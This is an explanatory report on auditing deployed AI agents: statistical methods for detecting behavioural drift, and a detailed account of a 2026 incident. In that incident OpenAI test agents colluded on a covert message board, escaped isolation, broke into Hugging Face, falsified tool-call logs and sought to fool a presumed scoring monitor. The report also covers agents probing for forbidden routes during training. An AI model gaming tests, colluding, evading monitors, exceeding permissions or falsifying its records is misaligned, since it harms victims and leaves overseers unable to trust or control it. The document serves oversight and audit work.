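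The main comparison used a single coding session with 1,242 user turns and 23 models from ten organisations. Seventeen of the models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Models from the same company differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points and Claude Opus 4.1 lost none, which also suggests that a model update can change an agent's behaviour. In a later extension, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 almost none.

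The change was often present at the first measurement and did not build up steadily. Compaction did not reliably undo it. Across 169 compactions in 57 real sessions, the average shift after compaction was -0.03 points, within the range the researchers had decided in advance to treat as no effect.

The size of the change is uncertain. Across the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average loss of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges from different model families disagreed on whether there was a loss at all. They agreed more about which models changed more. In the main comparison, all 23 models read a session produced by a Claude model, so the results show how models respond to another agent's work and not necessarily to their own. Unrelated real sessions had a similar effect, which suggests that the cause is agent work in general and not the history of one session.

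A change of tone does not breach the card, but it had some practical effects. In tests without tools, the Anthropic models more often ignored an instruction to reply with only a single command. Ding and colleagues compared points within each session, so their results cannot show whether a session in June starts out differently from one in January.

### When divergence settles

An agent's behaviour may drift for a while and then level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that models' output diverged from a reference over many turns, but the divergence then fluctuated around a stable level. This happened on artificial rewriting tasks and in τ-bench, the test with simulated customers. Reminding the models of the goal reduced the level of divergence. The paper's baseline figures for τ-bench describe the model that plays the customer, so they may not apply to the agent serving it.

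This finding is compatible with the studies of lost rules. Divergence settles only if something keeps correcting the behaviour, such as an instruction that remains in the context or a regular reminder. When a summary drops a rule that exists nowhere else, that correction stops until the user repeats the rule or a new session begins, and further compactions can remove other rules. Ding and colleagues' results look more like settling, since the change in tone came early and then declined slightly.

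An agent can also stop following its constraints while still pursuing its goal. Research on goal drift, such as the 2025 work by Arike and colleagues cited in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), examines whether an agent continues to follow its original objective over time. Salle and colleagues' coding agents could do well on a test of goal drift because their summaries kept the task but dropped the rules against cheating.

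An agent's behaviour can stabilise at an unacceptable level. If the shopping agent settles at asking before 5% of its small purchases, a comparison of July with June will show no change. The auditor will see the difference only by comparing July with January.

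## Detecting drift statistically across sessions

To find out whether the shopping agent has changed since January, an auditor chooses a few features of its traces to count, takes January's sessions as the baseline, and measures how far later sessions differ from it. The auditor sets a threshold in advance and investigates any difference that exceeds it. Most of the techniques come from factory quality control and are decades old. The hard part is collecting enough decisions to tell a real change from chance.

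### What to count

The share of tool calls that goes to each tool is the easiest feature to collect. It can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for, but it does not reliably show whether a change matters.

Rates tied to a rule are more informative. The missed-escalation rate is the share of purchases above 100 dollars that the agent made without asking its user. The auditor needs the share because the number of misses would double if users bought twice as many expensive products. The share of smaller purchases on which the agent asked anyway is a separate feature, and it is the one that fell between January and June. An auditor can compute a violation rate for any rule on the card, but has to use the same card, software and judge for both periods, because a stricter judge in June could raise the rate even if the agent hadn't changed.

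The wording of messages and stated reasons can also be used as a feature. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, with 1 as the highest value. Comparing texts this way can pick up changes in tone or topic that counts would miss, but an auditor can't tell from the similarity score alone what changed.

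All of these features depend on stable logging. If a developer starts tracing a function that AAP didn't previously record, the mix of recorded actions changes even though the agent's behaviour doesn't.

### Comparing tool use in January and June

Suppose a company runs the shopping agent for many users and samples 1,000 tool calls from each month. The last two columns show how much each tool contributes to two measures of change.

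| Tool | January | June | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 400 | 420 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| Open a page | 300 | 320 | 0.0002 | 0.6 |
| Compare | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the user | 100 | 50 | 0.0061 | 16.7 |
| Buy | 50 | 60 | 0.0003 | 0.9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.007 | 18.7 |

Jensen-Shannon divergence measures the size of the difference. It compares each month's shares, P and Q, with the average of the two:

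```
M = (P + Q) / 2
JSD = 1/2 × Σ P log2(P / M)  +  1/2 × Σ Q log2(Q / M)
```

The result is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two months have no tool in common. Bhardwaj and colleagues use this measure in their drift score because it is symmetric and bounded. Kullback-Leibler divergence, a simpler related measure, compares June directly with January and becomes infinite if June contains a tool that January lacked.

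The chi-squared test instead checks whether chance could explain the difference. For each cell, the auditor calculates the count expected if nothing had changed (75 calls to "ask the user" in each month), squares the gap between that and the actual count, and divides by the expected count. The auditor then adds up the results for all the cells. If the agent had not changed, the total for five tools and two months would exceed 9.49 in 5% of comparisons and reach 18.7 in about one in 1,100.

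So a divergence as small as 0.007 is strong evidence of change here. With 100 calls a month in the same proportions, the divergence would still be 0.007, but chi-squared would be 1.9, well within the range of chance. Two samples of 100 calls from an unchanged agent would have an average divergence of about 0.014. A fixed alarm level for the divergence therefore means little unless the auditor also fixes the number of calls. This is a weakness of Bhardwaj and colleagues' drift score, which takes its reference mix from a single compliant session.

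The test assumes that calls are independent, but they aren't, because one difficult request can produce 40 searches. A safer method is to keep each session whole and shuffle the labels "January" and "June" among the sessions several thousand times. The auditor then counts how often the resulting divergence is at least as large as the real one.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

Suppose the agent missed 2% of required escalations in January, and the auditor wants to know if the rate has doubled to 4%. Two choices determine how much data this takes. The level, usually 5%, is the chance of an alarm if nothing has changed. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of an alarm if the rate really has doubled. For two windows of n decisions each:

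```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 - 0.02)²
  ≈ 1,140
```

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The auditor needs about 1,140 decisions in each window, counting only those that required an escalation. At that size, the auditor would expect 23 misses in January and 46 in June. With 100 decisions in each window, the expected counts are 2 and 4, and the chance of detecting the change falls to about 13%.

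A household that makes five purchases a month above 100 dollars would take 19 years to fill one window. The comparison is practical only for someone with the records of many users, such as the company that runs the agent. If that company has a baseline long enough to know the January rate almost exactly, it needs about 480 decisions from June.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor can recognise a miss with certainty. A program can do this if the log contains prices and approvals. If a language-model judge has to label the decisions, its errors make the difference harder to detect. Suppose it caught 72.8% of misses and wrongly flagged 5.9% of correct decisions, the rates of the filtered audit in the Purdue experiment. The flagged share would then rise only from 7.2% to 8.6%, and the auditor would need about 6,400 decisions per window.

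### CUSUM

Comparing whole windows wastes time, because an agent that changes on the first day of a window goes unnoticed until the window closes. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", updates after every decision. It keeps a running total of evidence for the 4% rate over the 2% rate and never lets that total fall below zero:

```
S(n) = max(0, S(n-1) + x(n))

x(n) = ln(0.04 / 0.02) =  0.693    if the agent missed the escalation
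x(n) = ln(0.96 / 0.98) = -0.0206   if the agent asked
```

Each x is a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the outcome's probability at a 4% miss rate divided by its probability at 2%. A miss is twice as probable at 4%, so it adds 0.693. A correct decision is slightly less probable, so it subtracts a little, and about 34 correct decisions cancel one miss. While the true rate is 2%, the total loses an average of 0.0063 per decision and keeps returning to zero. At 4%, it gains an average of 0.0079 per decision.

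The auditor sets an alarm threshold in advance. With a threshold of about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000, an unchanged agent will make at least 10,000 decisions on average before a false alarm. A total that starts at zero and gains 0.0079 per decision takes about 1,160 decisions to reach the threshold. From zero, a run of fewer than 14 misses cannot raise the alarm, because 13 misses add only 9.0.

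For a company whose agents make 40 such purchases a day, detecting the drift takes about a month, and false alarms are at least eight months apart on average. During that month the agents would make about 46 unapproved purchases above the limit, roughly half of which would have happened even at the old rate. A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

CUSUM works best for the change it is tuned to. If the rate rises only to 3%, the total gains less than 0.001 per decision, and an alarm depends mostly on chance. An auditor who cares about a rise that small has to tune the method to 3% and accept a longer wait for an alarm.

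### Checking the dashboard every day

An ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when it is run once, at a sample size fixed beforehand. A company watching a dashboard instead reruns the test as decisions come in and reacts the first time the result is significant. With ten evenly spaced looks at the growing data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is eventually certain.

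Bhardwaj and colleagues make the same objection to the certification methods in their earlier framework. One method needs about 58 sessions on average to tell 95% reliability from 85%, compared with 184 for a fixed-size calculation. The 184 comes from a cautious general formula; a conventional fixed-size test with 95% power would need about 90, so the real saving is smaller. The certification method's error rate also holds only if the team follows the stopping rule it chose at the start.

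An auditor can detect drift with a test that stays valid however often anyone checks the results. The test works like a bet. The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the agent misses at most 2% of escalations. Each miss doubles the money, and each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.98 (0.96 divided by 0.98). If the claim is true, these odds give the auditor no advantage, and the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The auditor can therefore check after every decision and raise an alarm at 20 dollars, with at most that chance of ever raising a false one.

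The multipliers are the same likelihood ratios that CUSUM adds up as logarithms. If the agent misses 4% from the start, the money reaches 20 dollars after about 380 decisions. But the bet reacts slowly after a long good period. After 1,000 decisions at a 2% rate, the auditor has typically lost almost everything, and detecting a rise to 4% then takes nearly 1,200 more decisions. CUSUM avoids this delay by restarting at zero, but it produces occasional false alarms for as long as it runs. The bet is therefore better for testing a claim about the agent, while CUSUM suits an auditor who expects a sound agent to change.

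Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the bet to certifying the reliability of several agents working together, and measured an error rate of at most 4.71% for every permitted size of bet. The method requires the chance of a miss to stay at or below 2% at each step, given everything that came before, but decisions don't have to be independent. If an agent that misses one escalation is likely to miss the next five in the same session, its average miss rate can be 2% while its rate within bad sessions is far higher, and the guarantee no longer applies. The auditor can avoid this problem by counting sessions with a miss instead of individual misses.

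### The cost of watching many features

An auditor who tests 30 independent features at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm even if the agent hasn't changed. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of features, so the auditor tests each one at the 0.17% level. Detecting the rise from 2% to 4% then takes about 2,300 decisions in each window, twice as many as at the 5% level. The CUSUM threshold rises from 9.2 to 12.6, and detection takes about 1,590 decisions.

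That is a moderate burden, but it makes drift harder to detect in the feature the auditor cares most about, for the sake of testing 29 others that may matter much less. It makes more sense to name two or three features in advance, such as missed escalations and forbidden actions, and give them most of the allowance for false alarms. The auditor can still look through the rest for leads, as long as they report a surprising result there as drift only if it recurs in new sessions.

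### Fixed and rolling baselines

A rolling baseline compares each window with the one before. It adapts as the company's business changes, so those changes trigger few alerts, but it can miss slow drift. If the missed-escalation rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per window, it reaches 6% after 40 windows, and the agent makes three times as many unapproved purchases.

With 1,140 decisions per window, each comparison between consecutive windows has about a 5% chance of raising an alarm, so the auditor would get about two alarms in 40 comparisons whether or not the agent was drifting. Detecting a single step from 2.0% to 2.1% with 80% power would require about 315,000 decisions per window. Comparing each window with a fixed baseline doesn't require larger windows. By the twentieth step the rate is 4%, and comparing that window alone with the original 2% has an 80% chance of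 detecting the change.

Amazon Web Services' *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection* advises operators to build a baseline from early production data collected over a representative period, work out each metric's normal variation and seasonal pattern, and then apply control charts or change-point detection. The seasonal pattern matters for a shopping agent because a baseline from January contains no Christmas shopping.

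A fixed baseline becomes less relevant as users ask for different things. The auditor can correct for this by calculating the rate for each kind of task and weighting the June rates by January's mix of tasks. In the earlier example, the agent asked before 80% of purchases of electrical goods and 20% of groceries, and groceries grew from half of all purchases in January to nine in ten in June. Suppose the agent's own habits also changed, and in June it asked before only 60% and 15%. The raw rate would fall from 50% to 19.5%. With January's mix, the June rate would be 37.5%, so 12.5 points of the fall remain after the adjustment and the other 18 come from the change in what users bought.

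The auditor should sort tasks by what the user asked for, not by what the agent did. If the agent decides which tasks belong in a category such as "purchases that needed care", the adjustment can remove the change the auditor is looking for. Kinds of task that didn't exist in January have no baseline.

Repeating a standard set of test tasks avoids the problem of a changing task mix. Every week, the company could run the same 57 shopping tasks 20 times each in a simulated shop, which gives the required 1,140 decisions. The tasks have to run in the current harness with the current prompt. The company should run them both with empty memory and with a copy of the notes from real use, because drift caused by the notes will not appear without them.

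| Comparison | What it detects well | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Slow change that adds up | New kinds of task, or new rules |
| Rolling baseline | Sudden jumps | Slow change |
| Fixed baseline adjusted for task mix | Change in how the agent treats each kind of task | Kinds of task with few or no earlier cases |
| Repeated standard tasks | Change in the model, prompt or harness | Situations that the test tasks don't contain |

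A company can easily use both the fixed and rolling comparisons, since they need the same data. If it adopts a new baseline for a good reason, such as a revised card, it should keep the old one so that an auditor can still measure the total change.

### Silent changes to the model

When a provider replaces the model behind an interface without announcing it, the model name in the harness's log may stay the same. An auditor can test for such a change by sending the model the same short prompts at regular intervals, outside the shopping agent, and comparing the answers.

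A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so auditors have to compare distributions of answers. Suppose the prompt is "Name a kitchen tool in one word." In January, 200 requests produce "whisk" 120 times, "spatula" 60 times and other words 20 times. In June, the counts are 90, 85 and 25. The chi-squared statistic is 9.2, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large in about 1 of 100 comparisons. The choice of tool is unimportant, but the shift suggests that something behind the interface has changed. Both sets of requests have to use the same settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

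Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed a more sensitive version in *Model Equality Testing*, which compares whole answers by the strings of characters they share. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as compressing or further training the model. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public, and the answers from 11 services differed detectably from those of the published weights. A closed model has no published weights, so an auditor can compare its answers only with those saved earlier.

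A cheaper method uses the probabilities of each possible next token, which only some providers return. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token at a time and test whether the average probabilities have changed. They report detecting changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. A method this sensitive will also detect changes that make no practical difference to the agent.

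Detecting a model change is still useful, because the auditor then knows when to stop relying on old results. Bhardwaj and colleagues limit each reliability certificate to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents it was measured on. If any of these changes, the company has to measure again.

### AAP's drift function

AAP includes a function that takes an Alignment Card and a list of recent traces and returns alerts, each with a similarity score and a "drift direction". Mnemom says a command-line version does the same for a folder of traces, using what it calls SSM analysis. The package page for version 0.4.0, *Agent Alignment Protocol*, describes the function the same way. Neither description gives an alarm threshold, a minimum number of traces or a false-alarm rate.

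A more basic limit is that the function receives the card and recent traces but no traces from a reference period, so it appears to compare the recent traces with the card. The shopping agent went from asking about half of its small purchases to asking about hardly any, but the card never required it to ask, so this change would not necessarily move it further from the card. An auditor could work around this by scoring the January and June traces separately against the same card and comparing the two sets of scores, though the result would be only as good as AAP's similarity score.

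### Nautilus Compass and its anchor texts

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a tool for coding agents that uses embeddings to compare each user prompt with two sets of short texts, called anchors. Positive anchors describe good working habits, such as checking that a website loads after an update. Negative anchors describe mistakes the user has complained about. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest positive anchors minus its average similarity to the three closest negative ones, with weights that reflect past feedback. If the score is below -0.032, the tool normally adds a warning to the agent's context.

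The tool, which Wang calls drift detection, scores what the user writes and not what the agent does, so for an auditor it is closer to a measure of the task mix. The average score falls when users start asking for riskier things, even if the agent handles every request well, and it doesn't move if the agent becomes careless while the requests stay the same.

The score's accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the anchors. Wang tested it on 100 invented prompts, half of them problematic, and measured accuracy as AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random good prompt above a random problematic one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

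| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Anchors written as maxims, such as "verify before claiming done" | 0.51 |
| Anchors rewritten as first-person descriptions of a task | 0.79 |
| A better embedding model, and a new way of averaging | 0.84 |
| Ten more negative anchors, based on prompts the tool had misjudged | 0.92 |

The same principles went from useless to fairly useful when Wang rewrote them in the style of real prompts. The 0.92 figure is too optimistic, as Wang acknowledges, because the last ten anchors came from errors on the same 100 prompts. In the paper's summary, Wang claims an AUC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real sessions, but in the evaluation section Wang describes only how that test was built and promises the results later.

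There is also little evidence that the warnings help. Across six models and 20 problematic prompts, they made no significant difference overall. Of four kinds of behaviour, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly (p < 0.05). That improvement would not be significant after the usual correction for four tests, which requires p below 0.0125, since Wang's figures correspond to about 0.03.

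The tool also adjusts its anchors and their weights as users confirm or reject warnings. This may improve the warnings, but it means the January and June scores are not measured the same way. To compare them, an auditor would have to score both months again with one frozen set of anchors, which is possible because the tool keeps a tamper-evident log of changes to the anchors.

### The Agent Stability Index

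An index that combines many features needs only one alarm rule. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes the Agent Stability Index, which averages 12 measures in four groups:

| Group | Weight | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers, similarity of reasoning, accuracy of stated confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | Choice of tools, their order, the values passed to them |
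| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, messages needed for a handoff, division of roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of answers, new kinds of error, human interventions |

Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index then covers rolling windows of 50 interactions, and the alarm goes off if the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

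The weighted average can hide a serious change. If all three boundary measures fell to zero and the other nine stayed perfect, the index would be 0.80 and would not trigger an alarm. The baseline is also too short for rare events. An agent that misses 2% of its escalations has a 67% chance of missing none in 20 opportunities, so its baseline would usually look perfect. If the windows move forward one interaction at a time, three consecutive windows share 48 of their 50 interactions, so waiting for three adds little protection against chance.

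Rath reports that task success fell from 87.3% in stable systems to 50.6% in drifting ones, and that drift first became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. These figures come from 847 workflows in a simulation of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, not from observed agents. The simulation's parameters also supplied the correct answers, so the results reflect the simulator's assumptions, and the very small p-values show only that it produced those results consistently. Rath's list of limitations mentions financial services data and observation periods of up to 18 months, which could wrongly suggest that real systems were observed for that long. The paper provides no evidence of how often deployed agents drift or how well the index would detect it. An auditor could still reasonably try the measures one at a time.

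### After an alarm

When CUSUM crosses its threshold, the auditor should first check whether the way actions are logged has changed, since a renamed tool or a missing price field can trigger an alarm by itself. The auditor should then check whether the mix of tasks has changed. If neither explains the alarm, the date when the running total was last zero shows roughly when the change in behaviour began. The auditor can then compare that date with the history of the model, the prompt, the tools, the card and the agent's notes.

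If drift begins on the same date as a known change, that change may be the cause, but the date alone does not prove it. If the company changed the prompt and the provider changed the model in the same week, only reruns with one of them restored can separate their effects. Hafez and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their measure of how strongly each message shapes the reply, which cannot show where in a system a change began. They add that a system whose internal exchanges have changed may still produce acceptable answers.

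An alarm doesn't show that the change is harmful, either. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried non-prime numbers, they found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none. The model's behaviour had changed a lot, but neither version could do the task. Similarly, if the shopping agent asks less often because it has learned which small purchases its users always approve, some owners would welcome the change.

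The absence of an alarm is just as easy to misread, because it may mean either that nothing changed or that the window was too small to reveal a change. The auditor should therefore report how large a change the test could have detected. Stable behaviour can also be unacceptable. If the agent failed to escalate 2% of purchases above the limit in January and still fails to escalate 2% in June, every test in this procedure will pass, even though those purchases go through without the user's approval.

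## What audits of real agent incidents found

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies investigated, and OpenAI also gave access to researchers from two independent organisations, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. Their reports show how an audit goes when there are hundreds of agents, some records are false, and nobody knows at first whose agents they are.

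### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model, never intended for release, that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. They also used flaws in that service to reach the internet.

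In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. Between 8 and 13 July, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. In its own timeline of about 17,600 recovered actions, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face concludes that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of this kind.

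### How each company found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through the language models it uses to sort its security alerts. The agents spread through several internal systems over the weekend, and the company had locked them out by Monday 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company then used its own AI agents to read the attack log in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety systems couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines. At that point, Hugging Face still didn't know which company's model had attacked it.

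OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were involved when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents were by then attacking the company's infrastructure. While following up the alert on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and that its own investigation had also found the account and one of OpenAI's server names.

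OpenAI identified its agents by matching its records with Hugging Face's, nine days after the agents first obtained internal Hugging Face data and a week after the attack ended. If Hugging Face had kept no logs or had not answered, OpenAI would have had only a suspicion, based on the credentials.

### The warnings before July

OpenAI's later review found that the behaviour had started much earlier. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

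On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service. The next day investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the first one was.

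Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the incident as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The failure to act seems more important for an auditor, because staff correctly understood what the agents were doing two weeks before the attack, yet the run continued. Better logs would not have changed the decision to continue, but a rule telling on-call staff which findings require them to stop a run might have.

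### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and his two colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They received a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript, or more than 30 working years for all of them.

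Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out excerpts for the humans to check. The humans found the excerpts hard to interpret without a lot of context, and Wijk and colleagues admit that they often had to defer to the agents' analysis.

The team caught several errors by its analysis agents. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a subtler case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team asked a second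 analysis agent to review the write-up, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. This is an extreme form of Red Hat's worry that a judge may share the weaknesses of the agent it assesses. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

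The choice of transcripts also initially hid who had organised the cheating that led to the intrusion. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. From these, the team took "PHASEONE" to be a stage in one of the agents' projects. A later set of 1,196 transcripts, covering almost every agent that had used the board, showed that PHASEONE was usually the name of one agent, which had directed work by hundreds of others.

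### What the agents were looking for

Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI gives much the same explanation. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to find out how the test scored its answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to derive the correct answer to any task. They held these answers back because they believed a second program would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer by the wrong route. They hoped material on Hugging Face would reveal how this program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had no such program, and the agents could have got a perfect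 score by submitting the answers they already had.

This explanation has better support, because the board's messages show that the agents had the answers and so had little reason to steal them. The agents' reasoning also supports it, though that is weaker evidence, and analysis agents selected most of the excerpts. The 700 agents need not all have had the same motive. The agent that had organised much of the cheating also hoped, without much confidence, that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the machines it was supposed to attack in the test.

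Hugging Face could hardly have discovered the agents' motive alone. The agents took datasets about cyber tests, which they would have done whether they wanted the answers or information about the scoring. Finding out which they wanted required their reasoning and messages, which only OpenAI had. The evidence that agents knew they were doing wrong is stronger, because they admitted it in their reasoning. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, and joined in because they thought it would help the group.

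### Missing and falsified records

Hugging Face recovered only some of the agents' logs, from an outside machine the agents had used as a base, and deciphered most of the encrypted material. OpenAI's internal records were more complete but also had gaps.

To measure gaps in their transcripts, Wijk and colleagues searched for the action that produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages from the board. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Many transcripts were missing short stretches, partly because the agents' environments had sometimes reset and erased recent history, so the team believes it had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so the team estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

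Other gaps are harder to measure. The team saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the shared service. OpenAI made the copy of the message board on 20 July, a day after agents gained administrator rights that could have let them edit the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents edited it. Nobody has explained why a large share of the agents, including all eleven that the analysis identified as leading the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The team suspects an outside process shut them down. The attack might have gone further if they had not stopped.

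The agents had also falsified part of the record. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the log lists one command when the agent had run another. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The examples the team found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to deceive the imaginary scoring program, not human readers. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some cases the team knew about. A careful forgery would also be harder to find than a test message.

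OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts, unless the outside team received a different record from the one those graders and monitors use.

These forgeries weaken the usual reason for trusting a harness's record of tool calls over an agent's own account. The record is more reliable only if the agent can't access the software that runs its tools. Some of these agents could, so the record of their actions also needed confirmation from another source, such as Hugging Face's logs.

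### Medicare, Anthropic, Google and a British test

OpenAI took longer to find another case. On 18 June, OpenAI agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found out in August, at least six weeks later, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. The order of these dates suggests that OpenAI discovered the access itself rather than hearing about it from the government. For twelve weeks the government had no reason to search its logs or replace credentials, and many systems delete detailed logs within that time.

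Anthropic itself disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face. Google confirmed in September that it had had an incident in May. Companies usually confirm what someone else has raised, so outsiders, perhaps journalists, may have brought that incident to light.

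By contrast, when agents misbehaved in a cyber test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, staff were monitoring the test live and contained the problem within an hour.

| Case | Date of action | Date found | Means of discovery | Gaps in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | The victim's monitoring; then an alert at OpenAI and a comparison of records | Lost agent logs, nearly 10% of board activity, falsified tool calls |
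| Medicare portal | 18 June | August (OpenAI); 10 September (government) | OpenAI, before the victim knew | – |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Disclosed 30 July | Anthropic's own disclosure | – |
| Google | May | Confirmed in September | Possibly outsiders | – |
| UK AI Security Institute | During a test | Contained within an hour | Live monitoring | – |

The British result isn't a fair measure of what OpenAI could have achieved, since OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once. But faster review would have made a large difference. The agents went from their first command on a single Hugging Face worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. A nightly review of the logs might have found the attack halfway through, while a weekly one would have found it after the agents had copied the private data.

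### Routine review inside the laboratories

Laboratories read their agents' sessions even when no victim has complained. In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to the OpenAI incident report, this monitoring covers the models' reasoning and includes long-running sessions. But OpenAI had concentrated on coding work and monitored research runs, which include training and capability tests, less closely. The Hugging Face attack came from a capability test, for which OpenAI had also removed some of the safeguards that its customers' agents have.

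After the attack, OpenAI used models to search the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past training and test runs for similar behaviour. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

The review also found changes over the course of training. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the model probed its environment more and more often for routes it was forbidden to use. Some training tasks had accidentally rewarded this by giving the model credit for finishing, whatever method it used. The total rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, so an auditor who counted only the total would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious ones, such as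 those passing data that another agent wasn't supposed to have.

Nobody could have obtained these findings by reading single sessions, and they may be the most useful product of the investigation. However, they come from searches that OpenAI had improved with hindsight, so they are better evidence about known kinds of misconduct than about new ones.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It wants staff to be notified within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run, whereas the opposite presumption let the June run continue.

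OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also tested the automatic reviewer it offers to coding customers on a set of runs from the attack, and in preliminary results the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Both claims are plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly. However, OpenAI had already studied this attack in detail, and neither test measured how many false alarms a monitor covering every workload will produce. If staff receive many false alarms, the rule about pausing will become disruptive to follow.

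### Evidence in the hands of the party under review

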